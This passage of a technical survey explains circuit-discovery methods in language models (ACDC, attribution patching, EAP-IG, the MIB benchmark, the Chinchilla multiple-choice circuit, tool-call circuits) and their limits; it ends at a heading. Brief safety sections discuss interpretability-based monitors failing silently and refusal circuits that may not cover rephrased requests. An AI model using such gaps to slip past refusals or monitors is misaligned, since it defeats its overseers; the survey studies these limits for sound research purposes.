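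A low score doesn't always mean that the model uses a different mechanism. GPT-2 small answers only 60.8% of the three-person prompts correctly, so a circuit may score badly there because the model is unreliable. The gradient-based search also missed good circuits. On passive sentences, the circuit it found using those sentences scored 0.52, while the one it found using John-first prompts scored 0.85. The results from direct ablation are more convincing because every circuit it found scored at least 0.87 on the prompt version used to find it, and the failures for word order and letters remained.

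The same problem appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which have roughly 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Across the two models, only three of 14 pairs of indirect-object task versions transferred both ways, and three transferred neither way.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can get a good score by combining two mechanisms. They ran the circuit search on a dataset that was half indirect-object prompts and half repeated sequences of names for GPT-2 small to continue. The resulting circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks, about as well as a dedicated circuit for each. Yet the dedicated circuit for sequences scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task, and the one for indirect objects scored 0.24 on sequences. Nearly all of the combined circuit's edges came from one or both of the dedicated circuits. Someone who saw only the combined circuit's score could easily think the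 circuit was a single mechanism.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

The circuit researchers report may also be one of many that would have passed the same tests. Nobody can check every possible circuit in GPT-2 small, but doing so is feasible in a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested each circuit in the network by deleting everything else.

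Researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent assignments on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in total. Most of these contradict one another about which steps the network takes or where it takes them.

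Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, with 159 successful matches in total, so the interventions did not determine which algorithm the network was using.

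As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Keeping only the simplest circuits still left more than one. Testing on more inputs does not always settle the choice, because one circuit may match the network better on noisy inputs and another on inputs far outside the training range.

These networks differ from language models in ways that could exaggerate the problem. They had only one small task, and the number of explanations per gate fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on up to four logic gates at once. Their test was also lenient, because a circuit had to give the right answer but did not have to match how strongly the network preferred it. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained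 3,209 valid circuits. Rai and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues that found several circuits with little overlap for the same task in language models.

Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control the network. Each of the 85 circuits predicts the network's answers on the inputs the researchers tested, though the circuits may disagree on other inputs.

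### Consequences for safety

A developer who used the indirect-object circuit to estimate how often GPT-2 small names the wrong person would get a good estimate on the original template. If the prompt also contained "Mary was happy", the circuit would still name the right person almost every time, while the model names the wrong one about 11% of the time. The circuit would make the model look safer than it is, and the developer could not tell this from the circuit's score on the original template.

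The account was more useful for generating hypotheses. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model relies on detecting repeated names, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should confuse it. On prompts they wrote to test this, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

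In a safety application, a template might correspond to one way of phrasing a dangerous request. A circuit for refusing such requests could score 0.87 on that phrasing and still omit connections that matter for another, just as this circuit omitted the connections that matter for a second "Mary". People trying to get past the refusal choose their own wording, so developers would need to test the circuit on many phrasings and check its worst results as well as its average.

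## Automated circuit search and its cost

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by hand, planning each round of patching from the results of the last. A developer who wanted circuits for hundreds of behaviours, or for one behaviour in hundreds of phrasings, would need to automate this. Some programs test every connection directly, which is slow even in GPT-2 small. Others estimate the results of these tests, which is less accurate but fast enough for much larger models.

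### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide circuit research into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide which units will form the graph, and then patch the graph until only the necessary connections remain. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) automates the last of these. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The search goes as follows:

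1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold, τ.
2. Begin at the output and take one of the edges leading into it.
3. Replace the value on that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the other edges into the same node, then move back through the model, node by node, until no edges are left to test.

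A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a GPT-2 small behaviour that others had already analysed by hand, in which the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

ACDC did less well on the indirect-object task, where it found the negative name movers only at very low thresholds. Its results also depended on the values used to replace activations. For two tiny transformers with known workings, it recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros but performed poorly with values from corrupted prompts.

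The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect which circuit it finds. When either of two edges is enough to preserve the behavior, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other, so it finds only half of the mechanism.

### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. It relies on gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes as each internal value changes. One backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, produces the gradients for the whole model. EAP needs three passes:

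1. Run the clean prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and do the same.
3. Run a backward pass from the clean result to get the gradient of the task measure at every component's input.

Each edge then gets a score from the sending component u and the receiving component v. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the formula as

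s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂m/∂x_v

Here x_u is the output of u on the clean prompt, x′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and m is the task measure, as before. The gradient is taken at the input of v on the clean prompt. The score estimates how far m would fall if this edge alone carried its corrupted value. Researchers rank the edges by score and keep as many of the top-ranked ones as they want.

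The formula treats the model as linear between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose m is the square of one number arriving at v, and this number is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge lowers m from 9 to 1, a fall of 8. The gradient of the square at 3 is 6, so EAP estimates a fall of (3 − 1) × 6 = 12.

The estimate can also miss an important edge. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, the gradient is close to zero because a small change in the head's input makes almost no difference. A large change, such as swapping in the corrupted value, might still move the head's attention to another token.

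Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse this error for single components. If δ is the change in a component's output, then

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The matrix H describes the curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the output changes. The estimate is good when the change in output is small or the rest of the model responds to it almost linearly. Most of the error comes from later parts of the network, not from the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Researchers therefore can't tell from a component's own activation function whether to trust its score.

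Directly patching one head in the indirect-object circuit gave an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of any head in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a search that kept only the top 26 heads would have dropped it.

The size of the error depended more on the task than on the model. Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects. On indirect-object prompts, the error was 18% in GPT-2 small and 20% in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. On factual recall, it ranged from 42% to 69% across the five models they tested.

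### Averaging the gradient

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced a version of EAP with integrated gradients, known as EAP-IG. It replaces the single gradient with an average of gradients at Z points between the corrupted and clean values:

s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · (1/Z) Σ ∂m/∂x_v, for k = 1 to Z, with each gradient taken at x′_v + (k/Z)(x_v − x′_v)

In the example with the square, the five-step method takes gradients at the points 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3. These gradients average 4.4, so the estimate is 2 × 4.4 = 8.8, much closer to the true fall of 8. The extra points also help when an attention head attends almost entirely to one token, because some of them may lie where the head still responds to changes in its input.

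EAP-IG moves all components from their corrupted to their clean values together, so it needs little compute. But Zhang and Wang point out that each score then includes some of the effects of other components changing. Moving one head at a time avoids this but takes far more compute. With ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, it requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and a single task takes about 25 days on one GPU.

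Even exact scores for single edges wouldn't guarantee a good circuit, since two edges that back each other up would both score low.

### How the cost grows

The number of edges in a transformer follows from its shape. A head's query and key determine where it attends, and its value determines what it copies. Researchers usually count these as three separate inputs, each of which can receive the original token vector and the output of every head and MLP in earlier layers. Each MLP receives the same signals plus the outputs of the heads in its own layer, and the final output receives everything. For L layers of H heads, the totals are:

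- into the heads: 3H × [L + (H + 1) × L(L − 1)/2]
- into the MLPs: L + (H + 1) × L(L − 1)/2 + LH
- into the output: 1 + L(H + 1)

GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges. A dense model with 126 layers of 128 heads has about 391 million. Doubling both the layers and the heads per layer multiplies the number of edges by about 16.

| Method | What it runs for each batch of prompts | GPT-2 small | 126 layers of 128 heads |
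|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Up to one forward pass per edge | 32,491 | 391 million |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | 3 | 3 |
| EAP-IG on the model's inputs, five steps | About five forward and backward passes | 5 pairs | 5 pairs |
| EAP-IG on each layer's activations, five steps | About five forward and backward passes per layer | 60 pairs | 630 pairs |

At one second per pass, 391 million passes would take more than 12 years. ACDC can skip some edges, since an edge into a component that has already lost all its outputs can't affect anything. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports that ACDC used between 3,401 and 19,940 passes for ten behaviours in GPT-2 small. When Seth and colleagues timed the search and a short evaluation together on the indirect-object task, ACDC still took 55 minutes, compared with 66 seconds for EAP and 87 seconds for EAP-IG.

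For the fast methods, checking the circuit can take longer than finding it. On GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang's EAP search took 1.6 seconds for 100 examples, while measuring the faithfulness of the resulting circuits at ten sizes took at least 12 more minutes.

Each pass also takes more compute in a larger model, and memory becomes a problem. EAP needs the change in every component's output at every token position. If each output in the 126-layer model is a vector of 16,384 two-byte numbers, a simple implementation needs about 53 gigabytes to store these changes for one 100-token prompt, compared with about 24 megabytes for GPT-2 small. Handling a few layers at a time, for example, can reduce this. Methods that use gradient descent to choose which edges to keep also have to store a trainable value for every edge.

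The compute needed for a circuit search at first grows in proportion to prompt length. Once the prompt has many more tokens than the model's vectors have dimensions, compute grows with the square of the length, because attention compares every token with every other. Long prompts are also harder to pair, because EAP and EAP-IG subtract corrupted activations from clean ones position by position, which requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens. When Seth and colleagues built pairs from a set of 334 harmful and harmless requests, they discarded 69 because the lengths didn't match. Matching would be harder for a long conversation or a record of an agent's work.

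Many large models also use a mixture of experts. Each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. With 128 experts per layer, the 126-layer model would have about 1.03 billion edges, not counting the routers. Patching can change which experts the router selects, so the clean and corrupted runs may use different experts. A gradient describes small changes that don't alter the selection, so it misses the effect of switching experts. The main benchmark for circuit search doesn't test this, because none of its models use a mixture of experts.

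### The MIB benchmark

Researchers used to compare search methods on different tasks with different scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track covers GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The four tasks are indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, split into an easy and a hard set. The benchmark tests each model only on tasks it can do reasonably well.

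The benchmark scores each method on circuits of ten sizes. The method ranks the edges, and Mueller and colleagues use the ranking to build circuits that contain from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They plot faithfulness against circuit size and calculate two areas. The area under the curve, called CPR, is larger when a method finds components that help the model reach the right answer. The area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, called CMD, is smaller when the circuits match the model's behavior closely. Faithfulness above 1 improves a method's CPR but worsens its CMD.

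The table gives CMD scores for Llama 3.1 8B, and a score of 0 is perfect. Information flow routes, the method in the last row, does no patching. It keeps an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input.

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Colours | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
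| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

EAP-IG on inputs did best on average across all the models and both measures. But in the largest model, plain EAP matched or beat it on every task except arithmetic.

Model size alone did not make the circuits worse. On the indirect-object task, EAP and both versions of EAP-IG scored 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Llama, but their scores in Llama were much worse on the science questions. Llama was more accurate on the hard science questions (79%) than on the indirect-object prompts (71%), so its accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

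Patching each edge directly was too slow for the two larger models. It had the best score on indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored a much worse 0.49 in Qwen, where EAP-IG scored 0.02 or better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly in Qwen because its slowness limited them to fewer examples, and because testing edges separately may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

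CMD is less useful for judging small circuits, because circuits with more than 10% of the edges make up 90% of the range it covers. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 5%, and 1 from 10% upwards, would still get a CMD of about 0.07. The scores of 0.01 rule out this pattern, but the scores on the science questions don't. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD for another reason. If a method correctly gives high scores to components that suppress the answer, its small circuits will include them, which lowers the faithfulness of those circuits and worsens the method's CMD.

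Relevance patching (RelP), a newer method, modifies the backward pass to treat some of the model's nonlinear operations as constants or linear functions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP had the best CMD on three of the five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two, compared with the scores in the original benchmark.

### Search methods from 2026

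Zhang and Wang reduce the errors in attribution patching by adding the missing curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ. They compute the product Hδ with one more backward pass, without computing the whole matrix H. In the example with the square, the correction of 4 brings the estimate from 12 to exactly 8. If the change is large, they divide it into K smaller steps and correct each one, which reduces the remaining error roughly in proportion to 1/K².

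In Llama 3.1 8B, the error for the top five heads on indirect-object prompts fell from 19.8% to 8.4% with one correction and to 3.5% with five steps. For factual recall, it fell only from 53% to 49% in Llama and from 61% to 57% in Gemma 2 9B, the largest model tested. In Pythia 410M, one correction raised the indirect-object error from 22% to 47%, because the change was so large that the curvature at the start was a poor approximation for the rest. Five steps reduced the error to 18%.

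These figures are for single heads. Zhang and Wang also tested whole circuits on six combinations of model and task from MIB, and the five-step version beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of them. On easy science questions with Gemma 2 2B, the largest model in that test, the five-step version had a CMD of 0.017, compared with 0.037 for EAP and 0.043 for EAP-IG.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which finds circuits without patching or gradients. It records activations on many prompts, then uses a form of linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. The regression sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights become the circuit's edges. On 17 small models with known circuits, CircuitLasso made 3.16 errors per circuit on average and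 took 16 seconds. EAP-IG made 2.98 errors in 49 seconds, and EAP made 3.61 in 34 seconds.

Regression finds correlations, which may not be causes. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues traced a circuit through sparse autoencoder features and found a link between a feature for hunger or thirst and one for words ending in "-self". They call the link spurious and suspect it arose because the two often occur in the same sentences. They also used the method on Gemma 2 9B, where it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method based on patching. That test only selected features at a single layer, so it didn't trace a circuit through the model.

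Khadka's MechRL tries to reuse what it learns from one search in the next. It uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to delete edges, with a reward for small circuits that stay faithful. After training on twelve behaviours, the same network found circuits for seven new ones. All the circuits were in GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG first had to cut the 32,000 edges to 3,000 because the network couldn't search the full graph. The table gives the size of the circuit that each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, with the number of forward passes in brackets. EAP-IG has no figure for passes because Khadka counted only those used to select edges, and EAP-IG needs none for that once it has the scores.

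| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number above 17 in a year | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Indirect object | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Reasoning from opposite statements | 155 (9,782) | 2,000 | 700 (2,494) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (9,599) | 2,000 | 700 (2,551) |

The last two behaviours were new to MechRL, and it needed about 40,000 more training passes on each to reach these sizes, so it saved no computation overall, as Khadka acknowledges. The comparison is more useful as evidence about EAP-IG, which found compact circuits for simple behaviours but needed up to 20 times as many edges for others, although ACDC's results show that much smaller circuits existed. For naming a country's capital, though, even ACDC never scored above 0.72.

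CircuitKIT, a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, combines 13 search algorithms with several tests of the results. They ran EAP-IG on two tasks in each of six models, the largest being Phi-2 with 2.8 billion parameters. When they replaced the components outside the circuit with corrupted activations, every circuit scored at least 0.91. When they used zeros instead, the scores on indirect-object prompts ranged from 0.24 in Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 in Phi-2. These circuits kept 70% of the heads and MLPs, so they are far too large to explain much.

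In one test, they looked for the components that make Qwen 2.5 1.5B refuse harmful requests, a behaviour that matters for safety. The circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests when the rest of the model had corrupted activations. When those activations were set to zero instead, the circuit leaned towards complying with the harmful requests. A developer who relied on the first result alone could think that protecting these components would protect the refusals.

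Seth and colleagues also used the rankings to choose which 30% of Llama 3.2 3B to delete, then measured how much of its accuracy on yes-or-no questions remained. The ranking from EAP-IG preserved 57%, hardly more than the 52% for random deletion. The best circuit method preserved 99%, but a standard pruning method that estimates each part's effect on the training loss lost none. Across ten ranking methods, the ones with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy. The test covered only one model and one task, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

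### Running the search and understanding the result

Searches that need little compute can run on large models. The number of passes that EAP needs doesn't depend on the number of edges, and a developer that can train a frontier model has enough compute for a few extra passes through it. Memory and expert routing would take engineering work, but neither is an obvious barrier. Published tests have used much smaller models. MIB scored complete circuits in a model with 8 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues cite a 2024 method, Edge Pruning, that ran on one with 13 billion. Researchers have analysed part of a circuit in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, but they did much more of the work by hand.

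There is much less evidence that the circuits an automated search finds would be faithful. Good scores in Llama 3.1 8B come mainly from short, artificial prompts with one-token answers, and the scores fall on school science questions. Rai and colleagues also found that circuits from automated searches in the same model often failed on a slightly different version of the task.

Circuits get harder to read as models grow, even if they remain as faithful. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or about 1.6 million edges by the same count as before. A circuit with 5% of the edges would have about 80,000 in this model and nearly 20 million in the 126-layer model. Wang and colleagues needed many separate experiments to explain 26 heads. ACDC and its successors automate the search for edges, but people still have to explain what the components do. Features could be easier to label than heads and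 MLPs, but training the dictionaries for a large model takes a lot of compute.

A ranking can still be useful without a readable circuit. An investigator could run EAP on a model that has behaved badly, take the 20 highest-scoring heads and patch each one directly, which needs only about 20 more passes per prompt. This would show which of those heads affect the behaviour on each prompt, though it could miss heads that EAP underestimated.

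## The multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model

In 2023, a Google DeepMind team analysed by hand how Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*). Chinchilla is more than 500 times larger than GPT-2 small, the model most circuit research used at the time. The techniques used on GPT-2 small also worked on Chinchilla, but the resulting explanation held only partly when the letters changed.

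### From the right answer to the right letter

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 exam-style questions, each with four answers labelled A to D. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the smaller model had some of the knowledge but could not match answers to letters. They studied how Chinchilla does this matching on six topics where it did well, but not how it retrieves the facts.

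Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Because the residual stream is a sum, one run is enough to calculate how much each adds directly to the logits of A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues then subtracted the average over the four letters. If a head adds 3 to the logit of B and 1 to each of the others, the average is 1.5, so its net contribution to B is 1.5. The subtraction leaves out components that only make the model answer with a letter, regardless of which. Together, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive contributions over 128 prompts.

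By looking at where these heads attend and patching the components that feed them, the team arrived at the following account:

1. "Content gatherer" heads carry information from the text of the right answer to the last position in the prompt.
2. "Correct letter" heads, working at that last position, use the information to attend to the right answer's label.
3. They copy the letter into the output and raise its logit.
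4. Later heads seem to amplify the result, though the team did not confirm this.

Other components among the 45 are less general. Some heads attend mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, and most of the MLPs contribute strongly for only one or two letters.

To test all 45 components together, Lieberum and colleagues ran Chinchilla on one question and replaced these components' outputs with their outputs from another question. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question. This test is weaker than the faithfulness scores in earlier sections, because the copied outputs came from a run in which the whole model had computed the answer. It shows that the answer passes through these 45 components, but not that they could produce it without the other 5,155. Lieberum and colleagues describe the earlier parts of the circuit as mostly undiscovered.

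When the team patched components one at a time, the two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects once later components could respond. The team had no satisfying explanation for this. Nanda, a co-author, wrote in a post introducing the paper that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale" but called the project "a many month manual slog".

### Changing the labels

The team also tried to work out what information the correct letter heads use. A head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, have 128 dimensions in Chinchilla. Keeping only three of these dimensions left the heads' effect on the answer unchanged. The team guessed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, so that a head whose query represents "the second item" attends to B.

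That explanation is incomplete, because the heads work less well with other labels. Removing the prompt's opening sentence or changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference. But with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

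The queries and keys for random letters pointed in roughly the same directions as those for A to D, but less strongly. The heads therefore seem to combine an item's position in the list with the identity of the familiar letters. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program describing how a head works, but warned that it omits details likely to matter for unusual inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D. The indirect-object circuit similarly stopped matching GPT-2 small when a prompt repeated "Mary".

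### Whether a small model's circuit can stand in for a large one's

Chinchilla was too big for the team to repeat the analysis many times. Tigges and colleagues instead found circuits automatically in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved 154 versions of each model during training. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks: the indirect-object task, choosing a later year, matching a pronoun to a name's usual gender, and matching a verb to its subject.

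For the indirect-object task, researchers measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected kind of attention head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. These shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so the models performed the task in much the same way across a 17-fold range of sizes.

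The heads that carry out the procedure changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady. A safety monitor attached to that head would have stopped working without any visible change in the model's behaviour.

Some roles also differed between models. The smallest circuit examined in detail had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger ones did. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers work against the right answer, but in Pythia the corresponding heads help by lowering the wrong name's score. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which examines how a suggested answer sways a model on multiple-choice questions, likewise describes a small set of middle and late heads in each model family. But patching three heads that read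 the suggestion reversed only 17 of the 76 answers it had changed, while patching three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10.

Researchers can therefore use a small model's circuit as a guide to what to look for in a larger model, but they still have to find and test the components there. For some behaviours, there is no small-model circuit. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla couldn't match answers to letters at all, probably because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

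Nanda drew a more favourable conclusion from the Chinchilla work. He guessed that circuits are messy in models of every size, and that small models are worth studying because experiments on them are much faster. This is a good reason to develop methods on small models, but a weaker reason to expect their circuits to predict what a frontier model does.

### The largest open models

Most of the earlier circuit studies in the 2025 survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* used GPT-2 small. The July 2026 animacy study by Punzo and colleagues is typical of more recent work. They looked for the components that make a model expect a person after "The victim was examined by the" but a thing after "The victim was blinded by the". Their largest models had 4 billion parameters.

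Researchers have causally tested individual attention heads in open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) reports the effects of heads that help Llama-70B filter lists. The strongest had an effect of 3.5, while more than half of those listed had effects below 0.1. These heads share one role, so they are only part of a circuit. In open models, researchers have traced circuits from input to output only at smaller sizes, about 8 to 14 billion parameters. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, uses features instead of heads.

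Llama 3.1 405B is the largest open model with a causally tested mechanism, but the test did not isolate components. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave the model short stories in which two characters each fill a container, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They argue that the model first retrieves whether the answer came first or second in the story, then retrieves the word itself.

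An experiment by Prakash and colleagues supports this. The right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, in the original story, and "tea", the first drink mentioned, in another story. They copied the residual stream at the last position from the other story into the original. In the middle layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. Since "beer" was the right answer to neither story, the copied activations must have carried the drink's place in the order.

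The same pattern appeared in the 405-billion-parameter model, in 80 examples per experiment. In these experiments, the team replaced the whole residual stream at chosen positions and layers, which shows where the information is but not which heads or MLPs put it there. They had enough compute for finer tests only on the 70-billion-parameter model. That model seemed to use the same procedure on stories from a different dataset but stored the information in different directions, so even within one model, the description of the algorithm carried over better than its exact location.

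### Tool use and long reasoning

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, looked for a circuit that determines whether an agent uses a tool, such as a program that writes files, or replies in text. They found that changing one verb in a coding request, for example from "write" to "discuss", could reverse the decision. The model's first output token shows the decision, so the usual patching methods apply.

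Researchers used ACDC to find a core of about 20 components in four Qwen3 models. They copied the core's outputs from a "write" prompt into a "discuss" prompt to measure how much of the preference for a tool call this restored. They also copied outputs from the "discuss" prompt into the "write" prompt to measure how much of the preference was lost. A score of 1 means the preference changed by the full difference between the two prompts.

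| Model | Restored by the core | Restored by random components | Lost without the core's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.41 |

In the two larger models, random sets of the same size almost matched the excellent results in the first column, so the last column is more informative. It shows that more than half of the preference survived without the core's signal in the 14-billion-parameter model, so other components must also carry the preference.

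A search with EAP-IG in the 8-billion-parameter model also suggested that the computation is widely spread. A circuit of 2,000 edges contained the entire core but had a faithfulness of about zero. Reaching a faithfulness of 0.81 took 100,000 edges, which connected 1,075 components, most of the heads and MLPs in the model.

Gong and colleagues got better control with a simpler method. They averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of prompt at one layer, which gave them a steering vector they could add to the activations or subtract from them. The vector switched every decision on the coding prompts. In customer-service conversations of roughly 5,000 to 16,000 tokens, with 16 to 43 tools available, adding it caused a tool call in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 37% of calls. A random vector of the same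 size changed at most 1.5%. For a developer who wants to limit tool calls, the vector is more useful than a circuit of 100,000 edges, though it is far from blocking them reliably.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching but studies only which tool a model chooses. An agent also has to fill in the arguments and act on the result, often many times in a row.

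Research on long reasoning is similarly piecemeal. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) patches heads at single steps of a logical argument. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) selects heads for 32 arithmetic word problems. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits for selected tokens and combines them into graphs of single sentences. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) maps how the steps of a whole reasoning trace affect one another in four reasoning models, but its units are pieces of text, so it doesn't identify a circuit inside the model.

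### Model size and task complexity

The effects of model size and task complexity are easy to confuse, because researchers often use large models for tasks that small ones can't do. Separating these effects requires varying one factor while holding the other fixed.

For a given task, larger models tend to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues found correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components in the circuit, depending on the task. The tool-call results also suggest that the computation spreads out as models grow, although a core of about 20 components would make up a smaller share of a bigger model anyway. Large circuits may still be faithful. On the indirect-object task, the best automatic methods in the MIB benchmark scored slightly better in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-2 small.

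Size may also matter less than design. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many heads he had to ablate to destroy 80% of a model's performance. For the task of continuing a repeated sequence, he had to ablate 28 heads in Pythia 6.9B but only 6 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. The two families also differ in their training data and methods, and ablating a shared part can disrupt several heads at once, so the counts are not strictly comparable. In the larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both names and facts were in the first layer, where ablation may damage processing that every task needs.

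The evidence that complexity makes circuits harder to find is more consistent. In the MIB benchmark, Llama's circuits were much less faithful for school science questions. In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG reached a faithfulness of 0.9 for indirect objects with about 3% of the edges. For animacy, which depends on the meaning of the whole sentence, Punzo and colleagues needed at least 7% to reach a lower threshold of 0.85, although they counted edges slightly differently. Their animacy circuits also transferred unevenly to related tasks. In Qwen 3 4B, which is more than 30 times the size of GPT-2 small, only 1.74% of the edges were needed for animacy.

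## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs get harder to read as models grow, and Anthropic has tried building them from features instead. It published two companion papers on this in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues explain the method and test it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, whose size the company has not published.

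The method produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced one another and the model's output for one token on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from these graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The cross-layer transcoder

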